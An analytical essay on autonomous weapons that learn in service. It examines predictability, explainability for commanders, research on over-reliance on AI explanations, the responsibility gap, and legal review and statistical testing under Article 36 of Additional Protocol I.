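Suppose an army launches twenty drones that all follow the same written rule. Each drone claims the nearest enemy radar that no other drone has claimed, announces its claim by radio, and dives on the radar. The drones don't learn, and a single drone is easy to predict.

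Together the drones are much harder to predict. Once some have claimed the nearby radars, the rest have to look further away, and a few might end up well beyond the battle. Which drone attacks which radar can depend on the order in which the claims arrive. Twenty claims can arrive in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and jamming that blocks some of the messages adds many more possibilities. Engineers can simulate only a sample of these. With hundreds of drones and several rules, the swarm might behave in ways that nobody can explain, even afterwards.

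The table correctly puts this swarm in the no-learning class, but that is not much help to a commander. The second measure covers only what a system has *learned*, so it misses behaviour that is hard to follow for other reasons. It has the same limitation for the combat system on the USS Vincennes, which Wood thought too complicated to follow in practice. Anyone who wants to know whether people can predict a swarm has to assess that separately.

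A swarm can learn even when none of its drones retrains a model. Suppose the drones share a list of places where the enemy has shot drones down, and every replacement drone downloads the list and avoids those places. A new drone has no experience of its own, but the swarm behaves differently because of what happened to earlier drones. The replay test would detect this only if engineers ran it on the whole swarm. So a swarm needs a separate classification from its drones.

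Real weapons programmes raise these problems too. Lundgren and Wood don't think swarming is a mature technology yet, but Chakour lists several American swarm programmes, including one for small bombs.

### A simple weapon can be more dangerous than a learning one

The classes leave out what a weapon attacks, where it operates, how long it stays active and whether anyone can stop it. These often matter more than learning. A rough formula shows why:

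**expected civilian casualties = encounters with civilians × chance of an attack per encounter × casualties per attack**

Landmines are in the no-learning class. If an army laid 500 of them in a field and civilians stepped on ten a year for 20 years, the mines would cause 200 casualties, assuming each one stepped on exploded and injured or killed one person.

By contrast, a ship's gun can have a low expected number of casualties even if it learns in service and is opaque, the combination that looks most worrying in the table. The navy switches the gun on for half an hour in a closed stretch of sea, and a sailor stands by to turn it off. If there is a 1% chance that an airliner with 100 people aboard strays into range, and a 5% chance that the gun would then shoot it down, the expected number of casualties is 0.01 × 0.05 × 100, or 0.05. If the gun learned to fire at everything it detected,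 the figure would rise only to 1.

These numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact values. In this example, learning changes only the chance of an attack in each encounter, and the mission's limits keep the number of encounters low.

The type of target also affects the chance of an attack. Lundgren and Wood think weapons aimed only at objects raise fewer problems than weapons aimed at people, partly because machines identify vehicles more reliably than they judge whether somebody is a combatant. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most existing weapons that find and attack targets by themselves are defensive. People supervise these weapons, which are meant to fire on their own only when a person would have too little time to react.

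Learning still affects how well these limits work. A time limit protects people by restricting both how long a gun operates and how much it can change through learning, since a gun can change less in half an hour than in a year. Limits on area or targets no longer restrict a weapon that can learn to extend them. A useful description of a weapon would therefore give its class, its limits and whether learning can change those limits.

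### Checking a weapon's class from outside

A government might promise that its weapons don't learn in service, and other governments would want to check. *Humanitarian Algorithms* argues that people can determine whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law only if engineers capture it, take it apart and test it. That claim is too strong for the weapon's owner, who already has the software. It seems about right for an enemy, because an observer who watches a gun shoot down a missile can't tell which of the five classes the gun belongs to.

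If engineers examine a captured weapon and find a program that updates its parameters while it operates, they have good evidence that it can learn. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the owner may have encrypted part of the software or installed a different version on other units. Two captured drones with different parameters might have learned separately, or one might be newer. Many attack drones also leave little behind to examine.

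Inspection would be easier if the owner cooperated. The owner could give the inspector a hash of the weapon's parameters, which is a short code calculated from a file that will almost certainly change if the file does. On a later visit, the inspector could calculate the hash again. A match would show that the file was the same, without the inspector having to take a copy home. It wouldn't show that the weapon used that file, or that it kept no separate memory, so the inspector would still have to examine the hardware and replay a recording. Many governments would refuse, because an enemy who knew how a weapon recognises targets could design better decoys.

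Explainability would be harder to check because an inspector can't determine it from a file. The owner could write down what the weapon has learned, and the inspector could test this account by using it to predict how the weapon will respond to new scenes she chooses. If her predictions are wrong, the account may be false, or she may have misunderstood something that is obvious to the owner's engineers.

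Even a successful inspection applies only to the software that the inspector examined. The owner could install a new version an hour after she leaves.

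## Whether commanders need to be able to explain what a weapon has learned

A commander can know more about a weapon than a foreign inspector can, because her side has the software and can tell her which version the weapon carries. But if the weapon's learning is opaque, even her engineers can't tell her what it has learned. Some legal writers see this as a reason not to use the weapon. Wood thinks a commander can use it responsibly without an explanation, as long as it is reliable and she knows it well.

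### The case for requiring an explanation

*Algorithmic fog of war* and Salmanowitz each supply parts of the case for explanations. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Before ordering an attack, a commander has to anticipate its effects.
2. To anticipate them, she has to know what the weapon responds to.
3. If the weapon's learning is opaque, nobody can tell her what it responds to.
4. Therefore she can't lawfully order an attack with that weapon.

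Premise 1 comes from the legal rule of proportionality, which concerns the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause and so applies to what the commander could foresee. As *Algorithmic fog of war* points out, the law doesn't penalise bad luck or reasonable mistakes. Commanders are still expected to take account of what they can find out about their weapon and the place they are attacking.

A commander using a shell mostly has to consider distance, wind and visibility. For a weapon that relies on AI, the article adds how many other people and machines are nearby, whether they are friendly, hostile or neither, and how the enemy might try to fool the weapon. Small changes in any of these could change what the weapon does. The article also describes how a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its developers had not looked hard enough for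 weaknesses, so the crews couldn't guard against weaknesses they didn't know about.

If explainable AI worked, it would help with premise 3. Salmanowitz expected it to let testers see which cues a weapon used in a simulator and how it treated unfamiliar objects. People could then debate whether the weapon is accurate enough to use, rather than whether anyone can predict what it will do.

The argument is ambiguous because "what the weapon responds to" can mean either which situations lead to which actions or why they do. A gunner has the first kind of knowledge about her shells. She knows how widely they scatter and can plan around it, even though she can't say why one landed 40 metres to the left of another. Sometimes knowing the scatter is enough to rule out an attack. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as an indiscriminate weapon in Zagreb because nobody could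 direct it at specific targets there, and the judges didn't need an explanation of any single rocket's path.

Premise 2 is plausible if it refers to the first kind of knowledge, and premise 3 is plausible if it refers to the second. The conclusion follows only if both refer to the same kind. *Algorithmic fog of war* more or less concedes this when it says that commanders can't audit an algorithm in the field and need only a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand. Its conclusion is also narrower than the one above, since it objects only to AI that is *fully* opaque.

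### What an explanation adds to a test

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because tests cover only the situations that somebody tried. Suppose a drone's neural network recognised every tank in testing. It may have learned to look for gun barrels or for tracks, and the tests couldn't show which because the tanks had both. A commander wants to send the drone over farmland where ten farmers are driving tractors that run on tracks. If the network looks for barrels, it will attack no tractors, and if it looks for tracks, it will attack all ten. A commander who thinks the two equally likely would expect five attacks on average, even though neither case would produce five.

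She could find out which case she is in from an explanation or from a test with one tracked tractor. The test would probably be cheaper and more convincing, but someone would first have to think of testing a tractor. Much of the value of an explanation is that it shows people what to test, so explanations are more useful to engineers before the weapon enters service than to a commander in the field. *Algorithmic fog of war* similarly recommends building in interpretability during development, then giving commanders simple restrictions based on the results, such as an instruction not to use this drone over farmland.

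A requirement could also cost lives if readable weapons are less accurate. Say an opaque weapon attacks the wrong thing on 2% of missions in familiar conditions and a readable one does so on 4%. In unfamiliar conditions the opaque weapon gets 30% wrong and nobody has any warning. The readable one would do just as badly, but the commander can see this coming and keeps it at home. If *s* is the share of planned missions that fall in unfamiliar conditions, then:

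**opaque weapon's mistakes = (1 − *s*) × 2% + *s* × 30%**

**readable weapon's mistakes = (1 − *s*) × 4%**

The two weapons make equally many mistakes when *s* is 1/16, or about 6%. The opaque weapon makes fewer below that, and the readable one makes fewer above it. The figures are invented, but they show that the two sides would need to find out how much accuracy a readable design loses and how often the weapon is used in situations its makers didn't expect. The readable weapon also avoids some mistakes by not flying some missions, and an army may need those missions flown.

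### Wood's case for testing and training

Wood's argument is about opaque weapons, since he sees little or nothing to explain in the others. If such a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. He argues that explanations written beforehand won't help much either, because nobody knows the angle, light and temperature at which the weapon will encounter each object. A list that covered every possibility would be too long to use, and a shorter one might leave out the factor that mattered.

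This argument seems right about explanations of single decisions, but it works less well against explanations of what the weapon has learned. A commander could use a short explanation such as "It looks for tracks" before launch, without knowing anything about the light. If the weapon uses a neural network, however, engineers may not have a true sentence of that kind to give her.

If people do supervise the weapon, Wood worries that explanations will give armed forces a false sense of security. An army might buy an explainable system, give it to soldiers who trained on a similar one, and assume those soldiers can catch its mistakes by reading its explanations. He calls this treating explainability as a "check box". He would prefer dedicated handlers, each responsible for one system or a small group of linked ones, and ideally training alongside it from its development onwards.

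Wood also thinks the place of use matters more than opacity. The AI pilots that DARPA tested in simulated dogfights were almost certainly opaque in some respects, but he isn't very worried about them, because there is little chance of mistaking the target when two fighter jets meet at close range. The chance would be higher on a city street.

Most of this is sensible, but it rests on his stated assumption that armed forces act in good faith, looking hard for faults and setting their weapons to hold fire when in doubt. A commander who can't rely on that has little more than the manufacturer's word that the weapon is reliable, so an explanation that she or her engineers can check looks more valuable.

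Wood's main historical example is also less clear than he suggests. He quotes an account that partly blames overconfidence in the USS Vincennes's combat system for the ship's attack on an airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the identification, which is closer to too little trust than too much. On either account the crew and the system worked badly together, but it's hard to say whether an explanation would have made things better or worse.

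### Soldiers and dogs

Commanders already give orders to soldiers and dogs without being able to see how they think. If that is acceptable, it may look odd to demand more from a machine.

The comparison with soldiers is weaker. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes "mission command", an approach used by many Western armed forces in which a commander states what she wants and why, and leaves much of the method to her subordinates. This depends on mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem, and subordinates who will use their initiative within limits. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several of these principles only in some contexts.

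A soldier whose orders no longer make sense can work out what his commander would have wanted. Suppose a commander tells a lieutenant to destroy the trucks at a crossroads to keep ammunition from reaching the front. If he finds the trucks full of refugees, he holds fire without needing a new order. A drone that has learned to recognise trucks will attack them, because it was never given the reason for the order. The commander can't observe the lieutenant's thoughts, but she and the lieutenant share a great deal of ordinary knowledge about refugees.

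Dogs are a better comparison, since a dog doesn't know why it is attacking either. Wood points out that an animal psychologist may understand dogs in general and still be much worse than the handler at predicting what a particular dog will do.

But the handler gained that skill by spending years with one animal, and a cheap attack drone explodes on its first real mission. The drone's short life matters less if every drone runs the same software and that software no longer changes, because a handler who has flown two hundred training missions with one of them knows something about all of them. However, the drones also share the same faults, whereas one dog's mistaking a farmer for a soldier doesn't affect how the army's other dogs behave.

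A handler's familiarity with a weapon is less useful once its software changes. An overnight update may make the weapon behave differently from the one she knew, and a drone that learns in flight may change between launch and reaching the target. Wood deliberately excludes such weapons, and his argument doesn't easily apply to them. A handler would need at least some account of what had changed since she last worked with the weapon.

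### Whether an explainable weapon helps the enemy

One military objection to explaining what a weapon has learned is that the explanation may help an enemy who obtains it. For example, an enemy who learns that a gun fires only at objects flying below 50 metres will fly higher. Some defences for AI systems also work well only while the enemy doesn't know about them.

The objection assumes that the enemy learns about the weapon mainly from explanations. Often the enemy can simply watch it. Suppose a gun fires at anything below a certain height, and the enemy knows only that this height is somewhere between 0 and 100 metres. The enemy sends in a cheap drone at 50 metres. If the gun fires, the cutoff is higher than that, so the next drone flies at 75 metres, and if it doesn't fire, the next one flies at 25. Each flight halves the range of possible heights:

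**remaining uncertainty = 100 metres ÷ 2ⁿ**

Here *n* is the number of flights. After seven flights, the enemy knows the cutoff to within a metre, even though no document has leaked. Secrecy therefore doesn't protect a simple rule for long if the enemy can spare some drones.

Opacity doesn't give much protection either. An enemy who captures a drone with a neural network can show it thousands of altered pictures of a tank until it classifies one as a bus. The enemy can then paint that pattern on every tank without understanding why it works. The drone's owner may be worse off than the owner of a readable weapon, because her engineers will struggle to work out why their drones are failing to recognize tanks.

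An owner can also understand a weapon without being able to predict each shot. The gun could draw a new cutoff at random for every target, somewhere between 40 and 60 metres. Its crew could explain this in a sentence, and the commander could tell friendly pilots to stay above 60 metres. The enemy could find out the range by watching, but neither the enemy nor the commander could know whether a missile at 55 metres would get through. *Algorithmic fog of war* mentions this kind of randomness as a way to stop enemies gaming a weapon, and warns that it makes the weapon less predictable for everyone.

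Explanations can also be restricted to the people who need them. Engineers and legal reviewers could go to a secure site to read a full account of what the weapon has learned, while the commander gets a short list of places and conditions to avoid. Neither document needs to be stored on the weapon. Restricting access in this way, as armed forces do with many other secrets, answers much of the objection.

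This answers only part of the objection. The short list is useful only if many officers have it, and then it will probably leak. An enemy who learns that a drone isn't allowed near tracked tractors may park tanks among them, although the law forbids using civilians as shields. A weapon that explains its decisions during an attack has to transmit the explanations, which the enemy might intercept or use to locate the weapon. A captured weapon also still contains its software, even if the documents describing it were kept secret. Simple rules are the easiest to recover from that software, so the objection is strongest against readable weapons that the enemy is likely to capture intact.

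### What happens when people see explanations

If a person has to approve each attack, explanations should help her accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Experiments suggest that explanations are much better at helping people accept right advice than at helping them reject wrong advice.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. A third saw only the detection system's verdicts, another third had a dashboard of explanations, and the rest could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. The experimenters chose the alerts so that the system was right about 14 and wrong about six.

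Accuracy rose from 62% without explanations to 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot, but someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%. The explanations may have helped mostly by making people more likely to agree with the system. The results for wrong verdicts also suggest this. When participants had first judged an alert correctly and the system then gave them a wrong verdict, they kept their own answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot.

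This study was small, and the task resembles targeting only in that it involved drones and suspicious signals. The participants weren't soldiers, they were looking at past events, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars. The AI system combined an assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications, and it was right three times out of four. Written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, though the drop may be noise.

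One result should interest designers of targeting displays, although the study was about used cars. Some participants could see whether the photographs and the specifications pointed to the same answer. When the two agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, even though the experimenters had made sure that agreement was no sign of accuracy. Seeing a disagreement made no difference. An officer whose screen shows that the radar and the camera both indicate a tank might be reassured in the same way, even if the same decoy has fooled both sensors.

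Whether the overall effect is good depends on what the mistakes cost:

**net benefit = *a* × extra correct advice followed − (1 − *a*) × *c* × extra wrong advice followed**

Here *a* is how often the system is right, and *c* is how much worse it is to follow wrong advice than to ignore right advice. If we use the car figures and assume, for illustration, that the slip is real, the first part is 0.75 × 4.7, or about 3.5, and the second is 0.25 × 2.3 × *c*, or about 0.6 × *c*. For a car buyer, *c* might be 1, and the explanations help. If following wrong advice kills a family and ignoring right advice lets a truck escape, *c* is surely more than 6, so the explanations do more harm than good.

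The effect of an explanation also seems to depend on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI changed their answer after reading a text explanation 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. People with experience changed theirs 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. They were better at telling the difference, but still not as good as one would want somebody approving air strikes to be. The experiment didn't involve decisions of that kind.

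The broader literature is not much more encouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations made no further difference. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises more hopeful earlier work, which found that explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A cropped picture with the supposed gun barrel circled might meet this condition, because an officer can quickly see whether it is a lamp post, but a fluent paragraph about why the vehicle is hostile probably wouldn't.

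The experiment closest to targeting tested how descriptions of an adviser's testing affected people's decisions, not how explanations did. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Then either an AI system or a human analyst gave advice, and the cadets could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time after advice from those described as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time after advice from the others. In a comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries, the description made almost no difference.

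Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education helps people trust AI to the right degree. It fits Wood's view that soldiers should go by tested reliability. But in this experiment, the description of how well the adviser had been tested gave no clue to whether its advice was correct, because the experimenters varied the two independently. The cadets' habit is good only if armies tell the truth about their testing. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, and people who know the answer have less reason to change it, whatever they have learned about AI. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the comparison group got 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

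In all of these experiments, people judged one piece of advice at a time. None of the experiments gave a commander a summary of what a weapon had learned and asked her where she would use it. The StarCraft study from DARPA's programme came closer. Its players read explanations after a game and then decided when to call on their AI helper, and the explanations helped. So the evidence against explanations is fairly strong for an officer who has seconds to approve a strike, but quite weak for a commander who has an afternoon to plan one.

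### Who is to blame for what a machine learned

The remaining argument is about who is responsible when something goes wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour because they can control and predict it. But some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do. If it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither control nor predict, nobody can fairly be blamed for what such a machine does. Matthias thought that society would have to give up these machines or accept the gap.

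Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, and they can't control what it learns later. The commander didn't choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it seems to hold her responsible for its choice. Nobody can punish a machine in any meaningful sense. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. (*Algorithmic fog of war* lists him among writers who have considered transferring accountability to the machine. He did consider it, but he rejected it.)

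One reply is that people can be blamed for carelessness even if they didn't foresee the exact harm. A man who lets a dog he has never trained run loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though he couldn't have known which child it would bite. Wood thinks it is reasonable to hold handlers responsible for the mistakes of military dogs, and the same would apply to a commander who launched a learning weapon without asking what had changed since its last test.

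*Algorithmic fog of war* notes that the International Criminal Court generally requires the accused to have known that the result would occur in the ordinary course of events, a much higher standard than carelessness. Some legal systems require only that the accused was aware of a risk and went ahead anyway. According to the article, even this lower standard is not met if the user has no idea what the weapon will do. That seems too generous, because a commander whose engineers have told her that nobody can say what the weapon will attack after a week of learning is aware of a large risk.

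The article is more convincing when it warns that people could use opacity to avoid blame. It discusses an American trader who was convicted of manipulating markets with fake orders, largely on testimony that he had asked for software designed to do this. If he had told a learning program only to maximise profit, and it had learned to place fake orders by itself, his intent would have been much harder to prove. The same would be true of an army that told a weapon to destroy as many radars as possible and deliberately avoided finding out how it did so. A law on negligence could deal with this by making the failure to find out the offence. National military law often already punishes careless performance of duty, though usually less severely than a war crime.

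Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable if her forces commit crimes that she knew about, or should have known about, and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them, even if she didn't order anything. But the doctrine requires somebody under her command to have committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. It can cover a commander whose crew keeps launching a drone that they know attacks buses, but not one whose crew has done nothing criminal. The moral idea behind the doctrine, that people who control a dangerous force have to keep watching it, extends to machines, but a court would need a new rule to apply it.

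The most persuasive reply looks further back, to the person who decided to field the weapon. Salmanowitz expected that officials would test a system, read its explanations and decide which tasks to delegate to it, so that responsibility for its failures would lead back to them. This doesn't strictly depend on explanations. Suppose an official approves a frozen weapon that attacks a civilian vehicle once in every 1,000 missions, and the army flies 1,000 missions:

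**chance of at least one such attack = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

The commander can't foresee which bus the weapon will hit, but she can foresee that it will probably hit one. She has accepted that risk on behalf of the people in the bus, and it is fair to ask her to justify it. Accepting the risk may be lawful, since the law allows some civilian harm, but she is still responsible for it.

Sparrow might answer that she is responsible for running a risk and not for this particular killing. He would have a point, since it would be strange to punish her as though she had aimed at the bus. But the same is true of an official who approves an artillery shell that sometimes falls short, and few people think artillery leaves a gap in responsibility that makes its use wrong. A state can also owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty, although relatives who want somebody to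 answer for a death may not find that enough.

How much of the gap remains depends on the class of weapon. It doesn't arise with weapons that don't learn, except where they are too complicated to follow for other reasons. It hardly arises with a frozen weapon whose learning people can explain. A frozen opaque weapon is a harder case because it may do something that nobody foresaw. But people tested the rules it uses, and the official above had an error rate to consider when she approved it.

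The gap also looks small for a weapon that learns in service in a way people can explain. If the imagined anti-aircraft gun raises its correction factor until its shells land on a village, the crew could have read the factor and worked out where the shells would fall. The crew might have an excuse if the factor changed in the middle of a burst, but then the blame falls on whoever let the gun change it that far without a check.

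The remaining weapons, which are opaque and learn in service, are the ones Matthias and Sparrow were mainly worried about. The official can't rely on an error rate of one in 1,000, because it describes the weapon before it started learning. The crew can't read what has changed, and the investigator may never find out. The argument still doesn't show that nobody would be to blame, because whoever chose to release a weapon whose behaviour nobody could foresee is reckless at the very least. But the blame would fall almost entirely on the decision to field the weapon, which makes that decision very hard to defend.

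## Legal review and testing of weapons that keep learning

A treaty that most states have joined requires them to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use before they adopt it. Reviewers usually do this once, assuming the weapon will behave in service as it did when they examined it. A weapon that learns in service may behave differently, and lawyers disagree about whether a state could ever field one lawfully.

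### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also contains the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, requires states to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". A state must determine, during the weapon's study, development, acquisition or adoption, whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Because the duty covers acquisition, a state that buys drones abroad must review them even if the seller already has.

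Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so they don't reject rifles just because a soldier could unlawfully aim one at a civilian. If that use would be unlawful only in some conditions, the state can forbid using the weapon in those conditions.

The protocol binds only its parties. The United States isn't one, but its own review programme is older than the protocol. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or falls into a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether Article 36 also binds non-parties as customary law, meaning unwritten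 rules that states accept as binding. Earlier writers had concluded that it did not.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure, require a permanent review body, or oblige a state to publish its findings. Outsiders know of only a handful of parties that carry out reviews.

For weapons that learn, the most important word in the article is "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross treats an existing weapon as new if a modification alters its function or comes after the weapon has passed a review. This caused little trouble when modifications were rare and reviews had, as Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* puts it, "a natural finish line". But suppliers now deliver some military AI as a service and keep updating it, and Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) raises the question of how large an update has to be before the weapon counts as new.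 The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to the review of cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance. US policy requires a legal review when the department intends to modify an autonomous weapon, and it has a separate rule on retesting.

### Why learning makes a review harder

The legal scholars McFarland and Assaad (2023) identify three difficulties in reviewing weapons that learn in service. The most basic is that the weapon's behaviour changes after the review. Their example is a weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target, like the imagined anti-aircraft gun with its correction factor *k*. Its purpose stays the same, but how it achieves that purpose depends on what happens on the battlefield, and the number of possible sequences of events grows quickly.

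Suppose that each engagement can raise *k* by one small step, lower it by one step or leave it unchanged. After 20 engagements there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible histories, but they lead to only 41 different values of *k*. A reviewer needs to check just those values, which she can do in an afternoon. With a neural network, almost every history could lead to a different set of weights, so she would have far too many to check one by one.

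Review is also harder because it must cover targeting law, the rules about what an armed force may attack and how. Traditionally, reviewers examined the weapon itself, for instance whether it could be aimed accurately enough, and left the commander to judge whether a particular building was a lawful target. If software makes part of that judgement, reviewers must check that it can do so lawfully, as Boothby, the retired air force lawyer, argued in 2018.

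The reviewer then needs a pass mark that the weapon must keep meeting as it learns, and the law for human attackers doesn't supply a number. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal spoke of "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Some commentators say that a machine should do at least as well as a trained operator, but that comparison can depend on when the weapon is used. If the operator misidentifies 2% of vehicles by day and 10% at dusk, while the drone misidentifies 3% at any hour, the drone does better overall only if more than one mission in eight takes place at dusk. Others would set the mark according to the harm a failure would do, which seems more sensible, since a mistake over open sea usually does less harm than one over a market.

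Finally, the reviewer may be unable to find out why the weapon acts as it does. McFarland and Assaad quote two lawyers who think an AI must be able to explain its reasoning in terms the reviewer can understand. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* adds that opaque systems are harder to test. The lawyers' requirement is probably too strict for a weapon whose learning is frozen, because good test results may be enough. It is more plausible for a weapon that learns in service, because testers can't run trials on next month's version, so the reviewer has to reason about how the weapon learns.

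Frozen weapons, which do not learn in service, can also raise questions of targeting law during the review, and their reasoning can be just as hard to obtain. Only weapons that learn in service keep changing after the review, and this makes both of the other problems worse.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers put a frozen weapon through 3,000 trials and it never attacks the wrong thing. By the same arithmetic as for the two ship's guns, a weapon that fails in more than 0.1% of situations would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and there is a handy approximation for it:

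**upper bound after *n* trials without a failure ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Even after a clean test record, a weapon that decides 20,000 times a year whether to attack could make 20 mistakes a year and still be within the bound. The testers would need 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent, and 3,000 flights past the same tank on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The trials must resemble what the weapon will meet in war. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) warns that a model's accuracy on test data can inspire too much confidence for this reason. Finally, somebody has to notice every failure, and the weapon has to stay the same throughout.

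A weapon that learns in service violates the assumption that it stays the same during and after testing. If testers let it learn during 3,000 trials, they may test 3,000 versions once each. If they switch learning off, they get a valid bound on the failure rate, but only for a version that will change soon after someone switches learning back on. An update may well improve the weapon, but the earlier trials can't show this because they tested the old version.

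If an army has 500 such weapons and each learns something different every day, repeating the 3,000 trials for each one would take 1.5 million trials a day. If a live trial takes ten minutes, that is 250,000 hours of testing every day, which no army could manage. If a simulated trial takes one second, 18 computers could do it. Daily retesting is therefore feasible only in simulation, and its value depends on how closely the simulator resembles the battlefield.

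Some bad updates would still pass the test. If 20 of the 500 weapons each day learned something that made them fail once in 1,000 situations, each of the 20 would have about a 5% chance of passing, so on average one would pass every day.

Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to sample. Ellis and colleagues calculate that a small colour picture, 256 by 256 pixels, can take 16,777,216⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different forms, a number with more than 470,000 digits. Engineers can find faults much faster than with random trials by searching for the situations in which a system is most likely to fail. But a targeted search doesn't give a failure rate, because the approximation above works only for trials chosen at random from the situations that matter.

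### Ways to reduce the retesting

Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. They can save a great deal of labour here, because the new version can't be much worse than the old one unless it makes new mistakes:

**new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of new mistakes**

Suppose engineers run both versions on 30,000 recorded scenes that they haven't used before, and the two act differently in 300 of them. People have to judge only those 300. If the new version made no mistakes that the old one avoided, the upper bound on the rate of new mistakes is 3 ÷ 30,000, or 0.01%. The bound for the new version is then 0.1% + 0.01%, or 0.11%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their sum is at least 90%, not 95%. If engineers compared each version only with the previous one, the bound would grow from 0.1% to 0.2% after ten such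 updates. They can avoid this by comparing each version with the last fully tested one.

For the 500 drifting weapons, this would still leave up to 150,000 scenes to judge every day. About 50 people would need a full working day to judge them at ten seconds each, which is little time to decide whether an attack would have been lawful.

Engineers can reduce testing further by proving that some behaviour is impossible. Ellis and colleagues explain that formal methods check a mathematical model of a system against precise requirements, without running the system. If engineers prove that the gun's software can never move *k* outside the range from 0.8 to 1.4, the proof covers all 500 guns and every future update. Since the aim point moves steadily with *k*, testers can also concentrate on the two ends of the range.

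Ellis and colleagues also note that these methods work poorly on large systems and that many of the guarantees hold only if the environment doesn't change. Somebody also has to write the requirement in mathematical terms, which is easy for keeping a number between 0.8 and 1.4 but not for "never mistake an ambulance for a truck", because nobody can define an ambulance in terms of pixels. Proof is therefore most useful for the parts of a weapon that people could already understand.

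### Reviewing what a weapon could learn next

On a plain reading of Article 36, a single review before fielding would have to cover everything the weapon might learn. McFarland and Assaad doubt this is possible except for very tightly constrained systems. Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews after fielding. Vestner and Rossi described one version in 2021, in which the weapon would be certified for a limited set of scenarios and its developers would then monitor it in use and report to regulators.

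McFarland and Assaad point out that reviewing what a weapon has already learned comes too late to prevent the use of an unlawful weapon, which is the purpose of Article 36. By then, the weapon might have spent a month attacking in a way that nobody had reviewed. They do see the appeal of such a review, because a weapon that has learned something is in effect a modified weapon, and it shouldn't matter that its own software made the modification.

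They propose that each review cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. The reviewers would have to be sufficiently certain that the weapon won't go beyond this before then. If they are, every new behaviour has passed a review before it appears, and the series of reviews satisfies Article 36.

The gun shows how this might work. Suppose *k* is now 1.1, and its shells stay inside a closed stretch of sea as long as *k* is between 0.8 and 1.4. The software can change *k* by at most 0.002 per engagement. Then:

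**engagements before the next review = distance to the nearest limit ÷ largest change per engagement**

This comes to 0.3 ÷ 0.002, or 150 engagements. Counting engagements is safer than counting days, because one very busy week could include all 150. If the reviewers are late, the gun can stop learning and keep firing with *k* fixed at its current value.

That last option matters because of the serious practical problems McFarland and Assaad foresee. Reviewers may be unable to reach a weapon in the middle of a war, the experts they need may be elsewhere, and each weapon may have learned different things. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention research on systems that would report their own learning so that users know when another review might be necessary, which a simple counter could do for the gun.

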